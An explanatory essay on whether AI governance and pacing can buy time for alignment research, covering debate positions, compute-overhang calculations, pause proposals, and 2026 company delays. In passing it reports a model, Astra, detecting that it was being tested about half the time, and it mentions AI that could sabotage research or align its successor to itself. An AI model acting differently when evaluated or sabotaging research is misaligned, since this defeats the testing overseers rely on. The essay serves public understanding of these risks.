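# Whether AI governance and coordination can buy meaningful time for alignment research when timelines are short

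## The argument that governance only delays the danger

AI governance consists of the laws, company commitments and agreements between companies or states that shape how developers build AI. Alignment research is technical work on making AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend, including when nobody can check what the systems are doing. People who fear that humanity could lose control of advanced AI often want both, but their money and working years are limited, and since at least 2022 they have argued over which should get more.

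One side of the debate argues, roughly, that laws, commitments and treaties can postpone dangerous AI by a few years at most, and that postponement alone removes no risk because the same danger arrives later. It concludes that anyone who wants to lower the risk should work on alignment rather than policy. The other side agrees that time is short and alignment is hard, but concludes that more people should leave alignment research and work on getting the remaining researchers more time.

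### The problem and the deadline

Frontier developers are the companies that train the most capable AI systems, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Much of the alignment debate concerns artificial general intelligence (AGI), which would match people at most intellectual work, and superintelligence, which would far exceed them.

One standard alignment method trains a model to give answers that human raters approve. Aschenbrenner (2023), in *Nobody's on the ball on AGI alignment*, explained why he expected this to fail for superhuman systems. Suppose a future model proposes a long series of actions and a large amount of code for running a business, and the owner wants to know whether the plan breaks any law. If nobody can understand the plan, raters cannot judge whether it is good, and developers cannot reliably prevent bad behaviour that they cannot detect. In his harder example,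 the model designs a more advanced AI and supplies a method for aligning it that is too complicated for humans to evaluate. They could ask the model whether the method works, but could not tell whether its answer was honest.

Solving that problem would still leave open whose goals the systems serve. In *Reframing AI safety as a neverending institutional challenge*, Casper describes technical alignment as getting AI systems to act on their operators' goals and intentions. An operator may intend something terrible, and Casper doubts that alignment is enough for safety.

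Alignment research has a deadline because AI systems may take over AI research. "Short timelines" usually means the expectation that AI able to do this will exist within about five years. Takeoff is the period between AI automating AI engineering and AI surpassing human experts in every field. If takeoff lasted several years, researchers could study each generation of systems before anyone built the next, but in a takeoff of a few months they would have to rely mostly on earlier work or on the AI systems themselves.

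### The five premises

The argument has no canonical text. Reconstructed from several authors' work, it has five steps, the last of which is the conclusion, and each step raises a separate question.

1. Dangerous AI may be only a few years off. How good is the evidence for that date, and for the danger?
2. Governance can move that date by a few years at most. One has to settle first what counts as bought time, since progress may speed up after a pause. Then one can ask how much of it a single company or country could gain, and how much an international agreement could.
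3. A later date lowers the risk only if somebody does something useful in the meantime. By how much, then, does each extra year lower it?
4. What must be done is alignment research. This depends on whether alignment researchers could turn extra time into results, and on what governance changes besides the date.
5. So the next person or dollar should go to alignment, not policy. That calls for a comparison between what one more person or dollar would achieve in each field.

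The first four steps can all be true while the fifth is false. Perhaps only alignment research can remove the danger, but the researchers need more time more than they need more colleagues. In that case, someone who gets them another year does more good than someone who joins them.

Short timelines make a delay more valuable but harder to achieve. If dangerous AI is three years away, a one-year delay adds a third to the time left for alignment research, whereas if it is thirty years away, the same delay adds about three percent. But three years is also very little time to pass a law or negotiate a treaty.

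### Who has argued this way

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), argued that restraint only postpones the problem. In *AGI Ruin* (2022), his list of reasons to expect that AGI will kill everyone, he wrote that the chips for training AI are everywhere and that researchers keep improving and publishing the algorithms, so weaker and weaker actors become able to build a dangerous system. He estimated that two years after the leading actor can destroy the world, five others can too. Restraint by all the powerful actors together "just delays this time limit - it does not lift it".

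Yudkowsky allowed one exception, a complete halt to progress in computer hardware and software worldwide. So his claim covers restraint by the big players, but does not rule out a treaty strict enough to stop everyone. His second reason for thinking time insufficient was that researchers can learn from weak systems that fail harmlessly, but the first failure of a sufficiently powerful system would kill the people who might have learned from it. He thought having to succeed on the first such try would be a terrible challenge by historical standards, even with unlimited time.

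Aschenbrenner's essay comes closest to stating steps 4 and 5. He estimated that there were about 300 technical alignment researchers, compared with perhaps 100,000 people working on machine learning as a whole, and counted about seven on the OpenAI team working on aligning superhuman systems. He classed evaluations, which test whether a model has become dangerous, as governance because they help to buy time but do not try to solve the technical problem directly. He wanted a billion-dollar research effort on the scale of the moon landing. But he was also "very excited" about evaluations and did not tell the people working on them to stop. His essay supports a call for far more alignment research, but gives much less support to the claim that this research should come at the expense of policy.

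In *Let's think about slowing down AI*, Grace (2022), an opponent of this argument, collected objections she had heard to slowing AI down. One, put bluntly, was that the attempt is futile because "you'll probably just die a few years later". Another, which bears on step 3, was that safety work may be worth most just before the risky system exists, in which case an early delay gains little.

Grace suspected that some of this comes from a bad mental habit of concluding that if nobody can stall AI forever, stalling it is worth nothing. She called this diagnosis possibly unfair, and it may be wrong about people's psychology, but her objection to the reasoning is sound. Whether "a few years at most" is a short time depends on how many years the alignment problem needs, which nobody knows. Grace also complained that the people around her applied a double standard, meeting enormous technical difficulties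 with enthusiasm but treating enormous political difficulties as a reason not to begin.

### The opposite conclusion from similar premises

The debate about buying time, under that name, goes back to a forum post of 5 November 2022, *Instead of technical research, more people should focus on buying time*. Larsen, Wasil and Jimenez, who wrote it, had until a few months earlier encouraged nearly every technically minded person they met to work on the core problems of alignment.

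Their background assumptions were close to steps 1 and 4. They expected AGI in five to fifteen years. They thought that AI was unlikely to be aligned by default, that current approaches would probably fail, and that the field was far behind where it ought to be. They therefore concluded that about 40 to 60 percent of alignment researchers should work on buying time, and they believed that about 20 percent were doing so. Their main reason was that a year's delay gives every alignment researcher another year to work.

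They originally proposed to buy time mainly by persuading companies. Their examples were conferences and conversations with the staff of AI companies, evaluations that might lead a company to hold back a dangerous model, and papers that demonstrate theoretical worries on real systems. They admitted to having even less experience with government than with the people who work on governance. Since their proposal had little to do with legislation, the argument that laws buy too little time does not directly refute it.

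Larsen and colleagues also made an exception for people with promising ideas about the core of alignment, who they thought should continue their research. They conceded that slowing the more cautious developers might let a less cautious one reach AGI first, which Larsen considered the strongest argument against their proposal. Within a day, a commenter, Linch, replied that if about 300 people work on alignment and 30,000 on making AI more capable, then by a naive estimate each person who tries to slow the 30,000 achieves a hundredth of what they would achieve in alignment research.

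Others have since gone further and attacked step 4. *AI Regulation May Be More Important Than AI Alignment* uses Yudkowsky's observation about weaker actors to argue against the case for alignment research. If more and more people become able to build a dangerous AI, one developer's success in aligning one powerful system doesn't protect anyone from the next developer. Yudkowsky's answer had been a "pivotal act", in which the first aligned AI does something drastic enough to stop anyone else from building an unaligned one. The post argues that the companies don't appear to be planning one, so safety has to come from global regulation of hardware or data.

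*The current bottleneck is political will, not research* reaches a similar conclusion by a different argument. It says that most of the best safety practices are basic ideas that were proposed from the start, but companies do not seem to adopt them under competitive pressure, so somebody has to enforce them. In *Why does LW not put much more focus on AI governance and outreach?*, Seehrich and Schmidt (2025) made a milder case to readers of LessWrong, a forum where much of this debate takes place. They wrote that governance could provide time to work out alignment, and that a world with aligned AI would still have to prevent a permanent totalitarian regime. As a precedent, they cited MIRI, the institute Yudkowsky helped to found, which had by then moved to public outreach after spending most of its history on technical research.

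Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but writes in a personal capacity, takes a position between the camps in *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*. He argues that safety progress takes time even if AI systems come to do most of the alignment research, because it still matters how long they have. In his view, someone who accepts that humanity survives some realistic scenarios only by slowing down, but still opposes slowing down, in effect plans to die in those scenarios. But he also rejects the advice to give up technical work and promote restraint almost exclusively. He thinks it is well worth learning how to make AI systems safe, especially those that would do alignment research themselves, even if alignment proves difficult.

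### How soon dangerous AI might come

In 2022, Larsen and colleagues gave an estimate of five to fifteen years, or between 2027 and 2037. Later evidence has strengthened the case for the early end of that range, though much of it comes from the AI companies themselves.

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, from June 2026, draws on public benchmarks and, at greater length, on data from inside the company. The benchmark most relevant to timelines is the length of the tasks that AI systems can complete, measured by how long a skilled person would need. In March 2024 Anthropic's best model could do software tasks of about four minutes. A year later the figure was an hour and a half, and a year after that twelve hours. The length now doubles roughly every four months, down from seven. At that rate it would grow eightfold in a year, from twelve hours to ninety-six, or more than two working weeks,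 by the spring of 2027. Anthropic expects that, if the trend holds, AI systems could in 2027 be capable of tasks that take a person weeks.

Tasks of that length would cover much of the engineering in AI development, and Anthropic reports that its model Claude wrote more than 80 percent of the code the company merged in May 2026. The company says the remaining gap is in judging which problems matter, which results to trust and when to abandon an approach. A long task with a clear goal differs from a research programme, so the trend in task length is not enough to predict when AI research will be fully automated.

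Critics have pointed to that gap. According to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic warns AI self-improvement could end in lost human control*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus called Anthropic's piece a "bait and switch" because it showed faster coding under human direction but no system improving itself. The article also notes that Anthropic did not break down how much recent progress came from AI doing AI research and how much came from more computing power, more data and human work. This omission is serious because only AI doing AI research would make progress self-reinforcing.

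Anthropic also describes a future in which AI progress slows. Returns to larger models may diminish, good research judgement may require an idea that nobody has had yet, or the supply of chips and electricity may fail to keep up. The company considers this unlikely because none of the trends it can measure has slowed so far. If one did, dangerous AI could be much further away, and both sides of the debate would have less reason to hurry.

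Some people doubt that advanced AI is dangerous, rather than how soon it will arrive. Carlsmith grants that if worrying about losing control of superintelligent AI is silly, costly efforts to prevent it are silly too, but he sets that view aside. Aschenbrenner takes the risk seriously but is optimistic because he thinks alignment is a solvable problem that nobody has yet made a serious effort to solve. Step 1 is only the claim that dangerous AI *may* be a few years away. The evidence of 2026 supports that claim but does not settle whether dangerous AI will arrive that soon.

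### Why the question became practical in 2026

A handful of forum writers discussed buying time in 2022, and by the summer of 2026 frontier developers were discussing it in public. According to Scientific American, Anthropic wrote on 4 June that it would be good for the world to have the option of slowing or temporarily pausing frontier AI development, so that alignment research and society's structures could keep up.

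In July employees of the frontier companies published *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), an open letter with 1,386 signatories, including Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI. They wrote that companies, governments and society might need an "option to buy time" to deal with new dangers, improve security and supervise AI more closely, and that competition keeps any one company or country from slowing down alone. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development, which means slowing the rate at which frontier AI becomes more capable without necessarily stopping it. They did not ask anyone to start slowing down, and they set no date for doing so.

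That month, Larsen went further and, with five co-authors including the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, proposed slowing the race to superintelligence so that its development would take many years, "maybe a decade or so", as Larsen told Axios' *First look* (2026). Kokotajlo said a delay gives society more time to prepare and to solve the problems that superintelligence brings, which is consistent with the reasoning in the 2022 post.

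Amodei then published two essays in the autumn. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, he asked for outside evaluators with employee-like access inside AI companies, for democratic governments and industry to govern the pace of AI together, and for the United States to seek coordination with China on safety while keeping its export controls. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published in November, Amodei (2026) still called a stop or pause infeasible and undesirable, but he wanted AI development to slow down enough for people to steer it safely. He asked for legislation with five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, speed limits to prevent AI systems from fully taking over the building of their successors, and pacing of the frontier as a whole.

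## What counts as buying time

A cap on chip production, an evaluation that makes a company hold back a model, and the speed limits that Amodei wants would all "buy time", but each changes the schedule at a different point. An extra year is more useful at some points than at others, and a year's pause may postpone dangerous AI by much less than a year.

### Four kinds of time

The simplest way to buy time is to delay the start of takeoff, which anything that slows the whole field today will do. Grace mentioned cutting the supply of computing power through rules on chip production and trade. Larsen and colleagues suggested that companies publish fewer of their advances. Their example was PaLM, a Google language model reportedly made 15 percent faster by a technique for running layers of the network in parallel. They reasoned that PaLM would probably have been that much slower if nobody had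 published the technique.

Governance could also buy time by making takeoff last longer, even if it starts on schedule. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) describes two such proposals from the AI Futures Project, the research group where Larsen and Kokotajlo work. One would require companies to do their AI research with older models, nine months behind the best in the group's example. The other would reserve 70 percent of a company's compute (its chips, and the data centres and electricity that run them) for customers and 25 percent for published safety research, leaving 5 percent for making models more capable. Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, calculates that cutting the share for making models more capable from 50 percent to 7.7 percent would lengthen an 18-month takeoff to 30 months.

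A wider lead buys a different sort of time, because it lets the leader slow down for longer before the next company or country gets too close. Better security against theft widens the lead by slowing diffusion, the part of a follower's progress that comes from the leader's published, copied or stolen work. In the scenario from *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026), halving the rate of diffusion lets the leader pause for about 15 months instead of 12 before the follower overtakes it. A lead delays nothing, however, unless the leader chooses to slow down, and it may prefer to use the lead to win.

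Finally, building the ability to stop later counts as buying time. Companies can agree today to halt any model that a chosen evaluation finds dangerous, and governments can learn to count chips and inspect data centres long before they want anyone to slow down. The signatories of *Pacing the Frontier* asked for this ability. It requires little in advance, but it is worthless if nobody uses it when it is needed.

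These aims can conflict. If the most careful companies slow down now, they may delay the start of takeoff a little but use up the lead that would have let them go slowly during takeoff. In 2022, Larsen and colleagues guessed that the more safety-conscious developers were over six months ahead of less careful competitors. They warned that if progress depended mainly on scale, a few very large projects would be in front, and slowing only the most cautious of them would probably do harm. They thought it would be much safer for the whole field to slow its publishing.

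### Why time near the end may be worth more

Larsen and his co-authors cared most about "end time". They imagined that AI progress continues as usual until a company is about to deploy a model that would improve itself into something transformative. An evaluation then reveals that the model is misaligned, so the company holds it back and warns other companies. End time runs from that discovery until somebody deploys such a model.

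They gave six reasons to value it. It gives everybody in the field more time, and by then the field should have more researchers and a better understanding of the problem. It also adds time for serial research, whose steps must be done in order. The other two reasons apply only near the end. Researchers would know which designs and training methods the dangerous systems use, so they could work on those instead of guessing, and they would have powerful AI assistants. The authors found it plausible that a year of alignment research with such assistants is worth five to ten times as much as a year was in 2022.

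That multiplier is a guess, and it depends on a condition the authors stated. The assistants must help alignment research more than capability research, or somebody must be able to hold capability back while the assistants work on alignment. If neither is true, better assistants also bring the deadline closer.

A thought experiment from the forum debate illustrates the same point about time that comes too early. If the world had stopped making semiconductors for one year in 2003, AI would probably have arrived later. But hardly anyone worked on alignment then, and those who did had nothing like a modern language model to test their ideas on, so they would have learned almost nothing from the extra year. The useful part of alignment research would also have happened a year later. On this view, the goal is to increase good research effort, and calendar time matters only as far as it adds to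 that.

The thought experiment is a much stronger argument against some delays than others. It is persuasive for 2003, and its proponent thought it probably held for 2013 and even 2018. By 2026 researchers had capable models to study and work with, so a pause would no longer leave them without any. The value of an early year also depends on why the alignment field grows. If people join because they have read the arguments or finished their training, the field keeps growing during a pause. If they join mainly because each new model alarms them, a pause slows recruitment too, and two of the six reasons become much weaker.

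### How computing power accumulates during a pause

The semiconductor halt would at least have produced a real delay. Many proposed pauses would stop the training of new models but leave the chip factories running, so their length overstates the delay they achieve. A twelve-month pause has a gross delay of twelve months. Its net delay is how much later a given dangerous capability arrives, including the effect of any faster progress after the pause. The net delay is shorter if unused computing power accumulates during the pause (a compute overhang) and speeds up research afterward.

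Gan's model of takeoff shows how an overhang works. It measures capability on an index that runs from 0 at the start of takeoff to 1 at its end. At any moment,

speed of progress = research productivity × research capacity.

In symbols this is dF/dt = φ(F) × (xK)^ε, where F is capability, φ(F) is research productivity, K is a developer's total compute and x is the share it gives to capability research. Productivity depends on the current model because models help to build their successors, and Gan assumes that it rises tenfold as F goes from 0 to 1. The exponent ε sets how strongly compute affects the speed of research. Gan sets it to one half, so quadrupling compute only doubles the speed. Gan also assumes that compute doubles every six months, which means it quadruples every year and research capacity doubles.

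At full speed, takeoff in this model lasts 18 months. Capability takes about 15 months to reach the halfway mark and about three more to cover the second half. During a pause, nobody builds a better AI model, so productivity stays flat, but capacity keeps growing because manufacturers keep making chips and companies keep installing them.

The following example is a new calculation from Gan's assumptions, not a result from the paper. Suppose all developers pause for twelve months at the very start of takeoff.

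1. Call research capacity on the first day 1. After t months it is 2^(t/12), so at month 18 it is 2^1.5, or 2.83.
2. Getting from one capability level to another takes the same amount of research on any date, because productivity depends only on the model. When capacity grows exponentially, the research done over a period is proportional to the rise in capacity over that period. A full takeoff therefore needs as much research as developers do while capacity rises by 1.83.
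3. Developers restart at month 12, when capacity is already 2. They finish when it has risen by another 1.83, to 3.83.
4. Capacity reaches 3.83 at month 12 × log₂(3.83), which is month 23.2.

Takeoff ends at month 23.2 instead of month 18, so a gross delay of twelve months gives a net delay of about five.

If the same pause begins at month 15 instead, capacity has already risen from 1 to 2.38, so developers have done 1.38 of the necessary 1.83, leaving 0.45. When they restart at month 27, capacity is 4.76. They finish when it reaches 5.21, at month 28.6, for a net delay of about 10.6 months. More new chips accumulate during the late pause than during the early one, but so little research remains that the chips save developers little time.

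The two pauses also add time at different points in the takeoff. Without any pause, the second half of the capability range takes 2.9 months. After the early pause it takes 2.1, so developers gain a year with the weakest model of the takeoff but lose over three weeks with the strongest ones. The late pause gives them a year with a model about halfway up the range, and the rest then takes about 1.6 months. "End time" can therefore be defined precisely as the number of months the world spends with AI above a chosen level of capability, and a policy can reduce that number even if it postpones the end of takeoff.

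However, "early" is relative. Gan's takeoff starts with AI that can already automate AI engineering and might be an excellent assistant for alignment research. By the standards of 2022, a pause at month 0 already buys end time. Whether the later pause is also safer is a separate question, since it means keeping a more dangerous model for a year.

### How serious the overhang objection is

According to Gan, the philosopher Nick Bostrom lists a compute overhang among the ways a pause can backfire. The AI Futures Project, which itself proposes a long international slowdown, warns that compute left unused under an agreement could produce a very fast takeoff once the agreement ends. Some opponents of a pause on giant training runs think the rebound would be even worse, because researchers would keep finding better algorithms during the pause, and companies that knew when it would end could buy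 chips in advance and start training on the first permitted day. Gan's calculation leaves out both effects because it assumes that the pause stops all capability research and that chips accumulate at their usual rate.

On Gan's assumptions, a pause always makes takeoff end later, though some people read the objection as saying that a pause gains nothing. The overhang can never cancel more than the 18 months that takeoff would have lasted without a pause. In one of Gan's simulations, the leading country pauses for 36 months from the start of takeoff and completes it at month 39.6, a substantial net delay of 21.6 months.

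But the worry is serious, because in the same simulation the leader goes through all of takeoff in 3.6 months after the restart, instead of 18. The pause gives people three years before takeoff, but if they need to watch each generation of systems before they build the next, they lose most of the time for doing so.

A slower takeoff makes an early pause less effective. If takeoff would normally last 36 months, then by the same arithmetic a one-year pause at the start produces a net delay of only two months, because developers have much longer to use the additional chips. A pause that comes long before the danger and does nothing about chips may therefore leave the final date almost unchanged.

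The objection is weaker if chips don't accumulate. The table applies the same arithmetic to several cases. "Half-speed" growth means compute doubles every twelve months instead of every six.

| What happens | Takeoff ends (month) | Net delay (months) |
|---|---|---|
| No pause, normal chip growth | 18.0 | none |
| One-year pause at month 0, normal chip growth | 23.2 | 5.2 |
| One-year pause at month 15, normal chip growth | 28.6 | 10.6 |
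| One-year pause at month 0, half-speed chip growth during the pause | 26.4 | 8.4 |
| One-year pause at month 0, no chip growth during the pause | 30.0 | 12.0 |
| One-year pause at month 0, no chip growth during it and half-speed growth afterwards | 34.5 | 16.5 |
| No pause, half-speed chip growth throughout | 22.5 | 4.5 |
| No pause, no chip growth at all | 31.7 | 13.7 |

If a pause comes with a cap on chips, the net delay equals the gross delay. If chip growth also stays slow afterwards, the net delay is longer than the pause. The last two rows suggest that rules on chips can produce much of the delay without a pause. Halving the growth of compute delays the end of takeoff by almost as much as a one-year halt to all capability research, because it makes takeoff longer. Even a complete freeze on chips does not prevent takeoff in this model, though, because better AI models continue to speed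 up research on existing hardware.

*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) independently reaches a similar conclusion. It assumes that researchers need compute for the experiments that lead to better algorithms, so scarce chips slow both hardware and software progress. If OpenAI's spending on compute follows the company's forecast, AI that completes month-long software tasks with a 50% success rate would arrive in 2033, compared with 2029 if the trend of 2019 to 2025 simply continued. Both dates now look late, because the length of tasks that AI can do has since grown faster than that trend. The four-year gap is more informative than either date, but it too is an illustration. The forecast also leaves out the case that people with short timelines fear most, in which AI speeds up AI research so much that chips hardly matter.

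A pause could slow chip growth even without capping it. Companies buy chips because they expect better models to earn money, and investors who see no better model coming for a year might spend less. But a company that knows when the pause will end has a reason to stock up, and one with paying customers still needs chips to serve them. Gan's model takes the growth of compute as given, which Gan lists as a limitation because pacing can change the incentive to invest. The net effect is uncertain and probably depends on whether investors expect the pause to end soon.

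A government can also preserve the time gained from a pause by limiting how much compute developers use for capability research afterward. An overhang speeds up progress only if developers use the extra chips for that research. Gan calculates that after a year's pause, a developer has four times as much compute and could repeat its original schedule exactly by giving capability research 12.5 percent of it instead of 50. Every level of capability would then arrive twelve months late, and the remaining compute could go to safety research or to customers. But the government has to keep enforcing the limit when developers have the most to gain from breaking it, and it needs rivals to accept a similar one.

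Some people have also defended the opposite policy of hurrying now so that no overhang builds up. One objection Grace collected was that faster progress today might make later progress smoother, or force it to be slower. This would make sense if fast progress used up a fixed reserve of chips. Gan's model has no such reserve, because the speed of research next year depends on the chips and models that exist then. Going faster now produces better models sooner, which speeds up research even more.

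### The difficulty of stopping late

Once chips are accumulating, a late pause seems better than an early one because more of the delay lasts and researchers have stronger models to work with. A version of this strategy on Grace's list was to get as close as possible to dangerous AI, then stop and do the safety work.

Pausing late requires very good timing. In Gan's takeoff, capability is less than halfway up the range at month 15 and complete at month 18. If a government decided to stop at month 15 but needed three months to pass a rule, inspect the data centres and make companies comply, takeoff would be over by the time the pause took effect. The government would also have to know that it had reached month 15, although progress had looked slow for over a year and was only starting to speed up. Anyone who wants to pause late therefore has to prepare the evaluations, legal powers and ways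 to check compliance before takeoff begins.

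## How much time one company or country can buy

In *How to pace the US frontier*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) at the AI Futures Project argued that the US government could make American companies slow down today without a treaty and with little setup, though preparation would make the slowdown cheaper and more effective. They called their proposals tentative, having spent about a week on them.

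### Four ways to slow a company down

Each of the group's four proposals lowers research productivity or research capacity, the two factors in Gan's model of takeoff.

The simplest option is a temporary halt to improving frontier models, including those a company uses only internally. To make the halt easy to enforce, the government could require companies to use all their compute to serve customers. Lifland and colleagues see a halt as a stopgap until better rules are ready.

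The minimum shares of compute, 70 percent for customers and 25 percent for published safety research, would leave up to 5 percent for capability research. At 5 percent, takeoff in Gan's model would last about 33 months. Auditors inside each company would check the shares, but they wouldn't have to decide which research counts as safety, which is often unclear. The company would have to publish nearly all the code and results produced with the 25 percent, so it would gain little by hiding capability work there. The government would also measure the best models and adjust the shares if progress was too fast.

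A third approach restricts which models may do AI research rather than restricting chips, as the AI Futures Project's nine-month lag would. Amodei proposes a "waiting period" of 60 to 90 days before a significantly more capable model may help build the next one, and a qualified agency could extend it. The delay would give people time to study a model before it helps build its successor. It would also postpone when an AI could sabotage research or align the next model to itself.

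The group prefers a cap on risk. Outside assessors would estimate how much danger each company creates, and the government would limit it, for example to a 1 percent chance of existential catastrophe per month. Companies could then go faster when they had good evidence of safety, and would have a reason to agree on safer algorithms even if those were ten times less efficient. But the estimates would be subjective, and the group concedes that this makes them easier for a malicious or incompetent government to abuse.

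Amodei similarly wants to block the training or deployment of models that reach certain capability levels without matching improvements in safety and security. Lifland (2026) replied in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* that limits on research compute are more promising for now. He still wants the government to be able to block models, because he trusts companies even less than the government to weigh the risks of their own work.

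### How much delay these measures produce

Lifland estimated that Amodei's waiting period, if it began in January 2027, would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about 3.5 to 5 months. Anthropic has already adopted a 14-day version that exempts safety work. If Anthropic kept to it throughout takeoff, Lifland expects the delays would be about two weeks and four weeks, respectively.

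The later milestone is delayed more because the delays accumulate. Developers build each generation of models with older tools than they otherwise would have, so they finish it late and start the next one late.

A new calculation from Gan's equation gives a delay of similar size. If, from the start of takeoff, developers can do research only with models from two and a half months earlier, takeoff lasts about 21 months instead of 18. Developers reach the halfway point of the capability range less than two months late, but the second half takes them about 4.3 months instead of 2.9. Part of the delay from a waiting period therefore comes near the end of takeoff, whereas an early pause shortens that stage under the same assumptions.

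These figures are very uncertain. Lifland's are medians of wide distributions, and he assumed, generously by his own account, that the waiting period applies to every small improvement. Amodei's rule would cover only models with significantly greater capabilities, so a company might keep improving its research tools in small steps without triggering it, unless regulators added the steps together.

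Anthropic has also postponed the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the first and usually largest stage of training, in which a model learns from a huge body of data. Lifland estimates that the postponement delays dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, although he thinks his model slightly understates the effect.

The effect is so small because Anthropic postponed one training run but did not stop its research. Its staff and models can still run experiments and improve algorithms, and the January run can use whatever they learn. According to Profile's *Anthropic отложит подготовку новой ИИ-модели минимум на шесть недель*, a Russian magazine report, Amodei acknowledged in a footnote that smaller-scale work would make up for part of the delay, though far from all of it.

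Amodei nevertheless called six weeks "substantial", because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Both assessments can be right, since a company can lose its place in the commercial race through a six-week delay that hardly changes when somebody builds a dangerous system.

### What companies stopped in 2026

OpenAI paused some training in the summer of 2026 after discovering that a new model, Astra, was extremely good at hacking. According to 80,000 Hours' *Why Silicon Valley can’t slow down AI on its own* (2026), the company stopped its biggest training run for a few weeks to tighten security and run more safety tests. OpenAI wrote in *Path to Astra* (September 2026) that it paused reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) for two weeks on models meant for deployment and held back its largest planned run until 28 August.

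The pause didn't settle whether Astra was safe. About half the time, the model detected that it was being tested, so good behaviour in a test was weak evidence that it was safe. 80,000 Hours reports that the testers told OpenAI they couldn't determine whether the model was safe, and that OpenAI released it anyway.

Anthropic's longest delay of the year was in releasing its model Mythos, which it held back from February to June. Amodei later wrote that the company probably lost "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead" as a result. But a company that holds back a finished model can keep developing the next one, so ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* does not count release delays as pacing.

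In November Anthropic combined the pretraining delay with a hold on the general release of new frontier models until it gets better at detecting misuse. It used the time partly for security. Profile reports that the company had found and fixed more than 18,000 security problems and moved dozens of specialists to security projects, with over a hundred more to follow.

A sceptical essay, Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, points out that nobody outside Anthropic can check the original November date or the January one, and that Anthropic alone decides when the work is good enough. Its author still believes the company postponed something. Anthropic's October stock-market prospectus had disclosed a delay of more than a month, and a false statement there carries legal risk. But Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5 in September and two more models on 9 November, so its commercial releases had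 hardly slowed.

These episodes show that a company can voluntarily stop some of its work, but they give little evidence that it can delay dangerous AI for long. Shortly before the November announcement, the research group METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, according to the Associated Press report in WSOC-TV's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. METR's researchers attributed much of the acceleration to help from AI.

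Competition also makes delay expensive. Dean Ball, quoted in Willison (2026), observes that companies recover much of a model's training cost in the few months before rivals catch up, so each week of delay leaves less time to earn it back. Google did not wait for Anthropic and released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). Since 2025, OpenAI's safety framework has let it relax some requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards.

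### How long a leading country can wait

A law could bind all American companies at once, but they would still have foreign competitors, above all in China. The US lead over these competitors is short, rarely more than six to twelve months according to Amodei. ChinaTalk estimates that China is six or seven months behind, and that it would be 13 or 14 months behind if it couldn't follow closely behind American companies.

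Besides drawing on published research and theft, Chinese companies can use distillation, which means training a model to imitate a better one, and adopt techniques that American companies have already proven. Chhabra (2025) told the US Senate in December 2025 that China meaningfully lagged only in compute and that distillation helped its companies stay close despite that. Anthropic's *Two scenarios for the US and China in 2028* similarly describes a substantial American lead in compute but a small one in model intelligence.

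Anthropic has a commercial interest in rules that hold back its Chinese rivals, and some people who study China distrust its account. ChinAI's *Anthropic's Dogma on US-China AI Competition* accuses the company of unfounded confidence and of ignoring contrary evidence. But Amodei wants to slow down, and a short lead is the less convenient finding for him because it leaves less time to do so.

A leader that halts may have more time than its lead suggests. In Gan's model, a follower that starts six months behind takes 12 months to catch up with a halted leader. The follower progresses through its own research and through diffusion, which closes 10.6 percent of the remaining gap each month and supplies 81 percent of its progress at the start. As the gap shrinks, diffusion contributes less, so toward the end the follower has to rely on its own much slower research.

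If the follower's own research runs at a constant speed, the catch-up time is

T = ln(1 + u) / δ,

where δ is the share of the gap that diffusion closes each month, and u is the ratio of diffusion to own research when the leader halts. A follower that learns nothing from the leader has no such slowdown. If it had kept pace from six months behind, it would catch up in six months.

However, the 12 months are an assumption. Gan took the six-month lead and the 12-month catch-up time from the AI Futures Project and calculated that a diffusion share of 81 percent would make them consistent, but nobody has measured that share. With the same catch-up time and constant research speed, a four-month lead would imply a share of 94 percent, and an eight-month lead 58 percent. ChinaTalk's estimates support the general idea that Chinese companies gain a lot by following, but they measure something different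 and don't confirm Gan's number.

A leader can gain more time by slowing down than by stopping. In the calibration, the follower's own research runs at about 13 percent of the speed the leader could reach with the same capability on the same date, so the leader keeps its lead as long as it moves faster than that. Because quadrupling compute only doubles research speed, the leader needs to use only about 0.85 percent of its compute for capability research.

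At that share, the leader completes takeoff at month 47 instead of month 18, just as the follower catches up. A 12-month halt at the start delays the end of takeoff by only about five months. At a share of 0.5 percent, the follower overtakes the leader after about 20 months.

The leader has this much room only if the follower depends on it. If the follower got nothing from diffusion and still kept pace six months behind, it would finish takeoff at month 24 whatever the leader did, and the leader could delay its own finish by at most six months without losing the race. The case for a long slowdown by one country therefore depends heavily on how much China borrows from the United States, which is one of the least certain numbers in the debate.

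ChinaTalk is hopeful about the same question, expecting limits on compute or on automated research to use up part of the American lead but probably not all of it. Delays in releasing models might even preserve the real gap, because Chinese companies would have fewer new models to learn from. In November 2025, Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* put the full cost of safety testing at about 1 percent of the cost of training a model. A modest requirement like this barely affects the lead, but it also buys very little time unless a test leads somebody to hold a model back.

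### When a domestic rule raises the global risk

Keeping the lead isn't enough to make a slowdown safe, because a country close behind can cause a catastrophe too. Gan compared several rules for the case where the follower races at full speed.

Counting only the leader's own frontier, a risk ceiling lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75 to 65 percent, and a lag on research models lowers it to 68 percent. When the follower is included, both rules raise the global chance of catastrophe, from 80 percent if both countries race to 97 percent with the ceiling and 87 percent with the lag.

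| What the leader does | Global chance of catastrophe | Originating with the leader | Originating with the follower |
|---|---|---|---|
| Races at full speed | 80% | 67% | 13% |
| Keeps monthly risk under a ceiling | 97% | 49% | 47% |
| Does research only with older models | 87% | 51% | 36% |
| Pauses for 12 months, all compute to customers | 71% | 53% | 18% |
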